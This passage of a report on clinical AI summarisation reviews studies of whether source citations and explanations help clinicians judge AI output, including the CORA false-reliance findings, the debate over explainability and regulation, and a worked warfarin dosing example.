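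Studies in working hospitals often measure outcomes other than whether source links help clinicians judge a summary. TechTarget describes a 10-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital physicians received nightly draft summaries from MedAgentBrief, which adds citations to reduce hallucinations. The physicians reported any inaccuracies, hallucinations or omissions and estimated the time they saved (Stanford University, 2026). This feedback includes only the errors that physicians noticed. UCLA's registered trial, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, compares a summarisation tool with usual care among 284 outpatient physicians and aims to reduce cognitive load.

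A crossover trial, in which each clinician works under both conditions, would better test whether source links help clinicians judge a summary. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Milazzo and Vemulapalli, 2026) used this design with 20 participants and 200 cases to test a record-search tool that cites a source for each claim. A trial could isolate the effect of the citations by giving clinicians the same answers in both conditions and hiding the citations in one.

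### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The most detailed evidence on citations and reliance comes from question answering. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions unaided. After each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could then change their own answer.

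Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the effect of CORA's advice depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported it:

| Situation | Desired behaviour | Supporting passage seen | No supporting passage seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switch to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

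Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, but in only two of 25 when no passage seemed to support it.

The published counts also show that average accuracy is a poor measure of well-placed trust. Physicians were right in 82.6% of the 736 decisions. CORA was wrong in 92, so if they had always copied it, they would have scored 87.5% but missed all of its errors. In the 44 decisions where CORA and the physician's initial answer were both wrong, no physician reached the right answer.

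These results don't prove that the citations caused the harm. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged the passages more generously. No group saw the answers without citations, and 23 decisions is a small number. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary answer correctness and citation quality separately. They also cite earlier work in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's stated trust.

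A passage linked to a summary can concern the right disease or drug without establishing the claim. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a simulated patient whose machine-written summary attributed a doctor's increase in diabetes medication to "worsening control". According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose of metformin because the patient tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood test had not yet taken place. As in the earlier intubation example, a source link would have looked correct.

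### Explanations and stated trust

Research on other kinds of clinical AI also shows that explanations can raise trust without improving judgement. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of explanation for a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians each reviewed five synthetic cases.

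The attribution explanations used integrated gradients to show which measurements had raised the predicted risk. The counterfactual ones showed which changes would have lowered it below a threshold, and the rule-based ones listed conditions that were enough to keep it high. After each explanation, participants said whether it had increased their trust, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), with 0 as neutral:

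| Explanation | Increased trust | Increased understanding of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Rule-based | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Attribution's lead was statistically significant but small, and the differences in trust were no longer significant when participants rated the three types again at the end. Attribution also led participants to change their ranking of the most important measurements slightly more often. About three quarters of participants preferred to see only the top few factors.

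The model correctly identified all five patients as being at high risk, so participants never had a reason to reject a prediction, and the study could not test whether an explanation would help them do so. The study also examined predictions based on vital signs and laboratory results, not machine-written summaries. A list of influential words mostly helps to explain how the model produced a sentence, so it may be less useful for thinking about a patient's condition than a list of influential measurements.

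Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found 10 that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust in AI. Explanations increased trust in five of these studies and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, they could increase or decrease trust, depending on factors such as the form of the explanation. All 10 studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and none tried to establish how much trust would have been appropriate.

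In one of the reviewed studies, Naiseh and colleagues examined how 41 medical practitioners used advice on chemotherapy prescriptions. The practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations. In earlier interviews by the same team, some clinicians skipped the explanations, while others used them to confirm what they already thought.

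Trust and accuracy can also change independently. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues in which annotations helped non-radiologist doctors make more accurate diagnoses but did not make them more confident. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised clinicians' trust by 17.5%. But the clinicians trusted the system's low-confidence diagnoses as much as its high-confidence ones (average scores of 6.96 and 6.95), even though the display showed the system's confidence.

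### Explanations and wrong output

Wrong advice can strongly affect clinicians even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

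University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study, led by Sarah Jabbour, of whether explanations can prevent this. In the study, 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some saw only the AI model's predictions, while others also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

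| AI model | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, a gain that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is possible, but the clinicians clearly remained vulnerable to the biased predictions.

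Explanations may add little even when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Also highlighting the influential parts of the image raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

Written reasoning has produced more encouraging results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Each group received either no help, a diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group given step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without help and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given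 only a diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct the model's errors. However, when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with the standard output (30.6%), though more often with the ranked list (80.0%). Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's output was correct, but not in a comparison limited to cases where its correctness was the same in every group. The benefit may therefore come partly from GPT-4 giving more correct answers, and not only from radiologists catching more of its errors.

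### Must clinical AI be explainable?

Doctors and philosophers disagree about whether clinicians need to know why a model produced its output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than explainability. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they do. If an explainable model is less accurate than an opaque one, choosing it could harm patients.

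Critics reply that a model's test results may not carry over to another hospital as well as a drug's do. In one of their examples, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. A doctor who knows which factors influenced an output may also notice that they do not apply to a particular patient.

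Blackman and Veerapen argue that doctors don't need an explanation of each output to compare a patient with the model's training population. They add that a wrong result can come with a sensible-looking explanation. They find the case against autonomous opaque systems compelling, but object that many authors treat any use of an opaque tool as handing over the decision.

Many clinicians want explanations of AI outputs. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, clinicians wanted to know why a system had marked a patient as high-risk before they decided what to do.

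Clinicians may want both reasons for a tool's output and proof of its accuracy. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a tool that suggests treatments. The psychologists valued seeing the factors for and against each suggestion and also asked for continuing data on the tool's performance.

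For generated text, Liu, Chen and Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, prefer traceability over feature attribution. They recommend linking statements to dated clinical sources where possible, separating retrieved text from the model's own synthesis, and having the system decline to answer when the source is insufficient. They give reasons for this approach but have not tested it. Their hospital has used a generative tool for dialysis rounds since April 2024 without prospective clinical validation.

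Their preference makes sense for clinicians reading a summary, because they can check it against the record. A doctor can establish that a dose is wrong without knowing why the model wrote it. When a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, doctors can't yet check the prediction, so the reasons for it may be the best available evidence. For summaries, causal attribution is more useful to the developer who has to prevent the next error.

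Source links are an adequate safeguard only if clinicians use them well, and the CORA results cast doubt on whether they do. Hospitals also need evidence of how often the summaries are wrong. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that developers should validate both the generated claims and their suitability for the intended use. It also calls for evidence of how a system performs in the actual workflow before anyone relies on that system without human review.

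### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. Source links could help with this review, but whether a summariser is exempt also depends on its intended use and the other conditions.

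Liu, Chen and Ko also note that the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of the high-risk systems it covers, and that the US Food and Drug Administration has guidance on planning changes to AI-enabled devices in advance. If a supplier replaces the model behind a summary tool, earlier tests of its source links may no longer apply.

Human oversight and a reviewable basis do not necessarily require token scores. Clinicians who are given an explanation may still be unable to use it to find an error, as the study of respiratory failure showed. A hospital that wants effective oversight should test whether its own staff catch errors planted in realistic summaries.

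### A wrong dose in a discharge summary

The warfarin example used throughout this report shows what each kind of evidence can contribute. The home medications list includes "warfarin 5 mg daily", a later line in the record reads "INR 4.2, warfarin reduced to 3 mg", and the summary reads "discharged on warfarin 5 mg".

A link based on text similarity would probably open the home medications list, because the drug and the dose both match. A hurried doctor could easily take this as confirmation. The line supports only the claim that the patient took 5 mg before admission, and the doctor has to notice its heading or date to realise this. A safer interface would show every recorded dose of warfarin in date order, with the reduction to 3 mg directly below the old dose.

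A token attribution that scores only the record would probably also rank the "5" in the home medications list first. The doctor would learn little more from this than from the link, and it could make the wrong dose look better supported. It does help the developer by identifying a likely cause of the error, and the earlier contrastive scores also show that "reduced" favoured the right dose.

Ablation can test that explanation. The invented logits from the earlier contrastive example give the following probabilities if the model has to choose between the two doses:

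| Change to the record | Probability of "5" | Probability of "3" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Erase "5" from home medications | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Erase "reduced" from the later line | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Erasing the old dose reverses the model's choice, so the error depended on that line. Erasing "reduced" makes the error more likely, so the model had used the later line to some extent. Changing the old dose to 7.5 mg would help show whether the model copied the old dose or used a learned default.

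These results suggest different repairs. If the model copied the old dose, the developer could place the latest medication changes next to the home medications list. If the model used a learned default, a rule that takes doses from the discharge prescription might work better. Either repair could introduce new errors, so it needs testing on many records, including ones where the dose did not change.

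The doctor who signs the summary needs the current dose more than the cause of the error. *One note in three* (2026), a census of errors made by three AI tools that write consultation notes, lists medications and their doses among the things to read closely before signing. It also warns about plans that a note records as already carried out, such as a choice between two antibiotics recorded as two issued prescriptions.

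Even the later line could be out of date if a doctor changed the dose again on the day of discharge and that order never reached the model. The links would still open the right passages, and the attribution and ablation results could still be accurate, but neither line would give the patient's correct dose.
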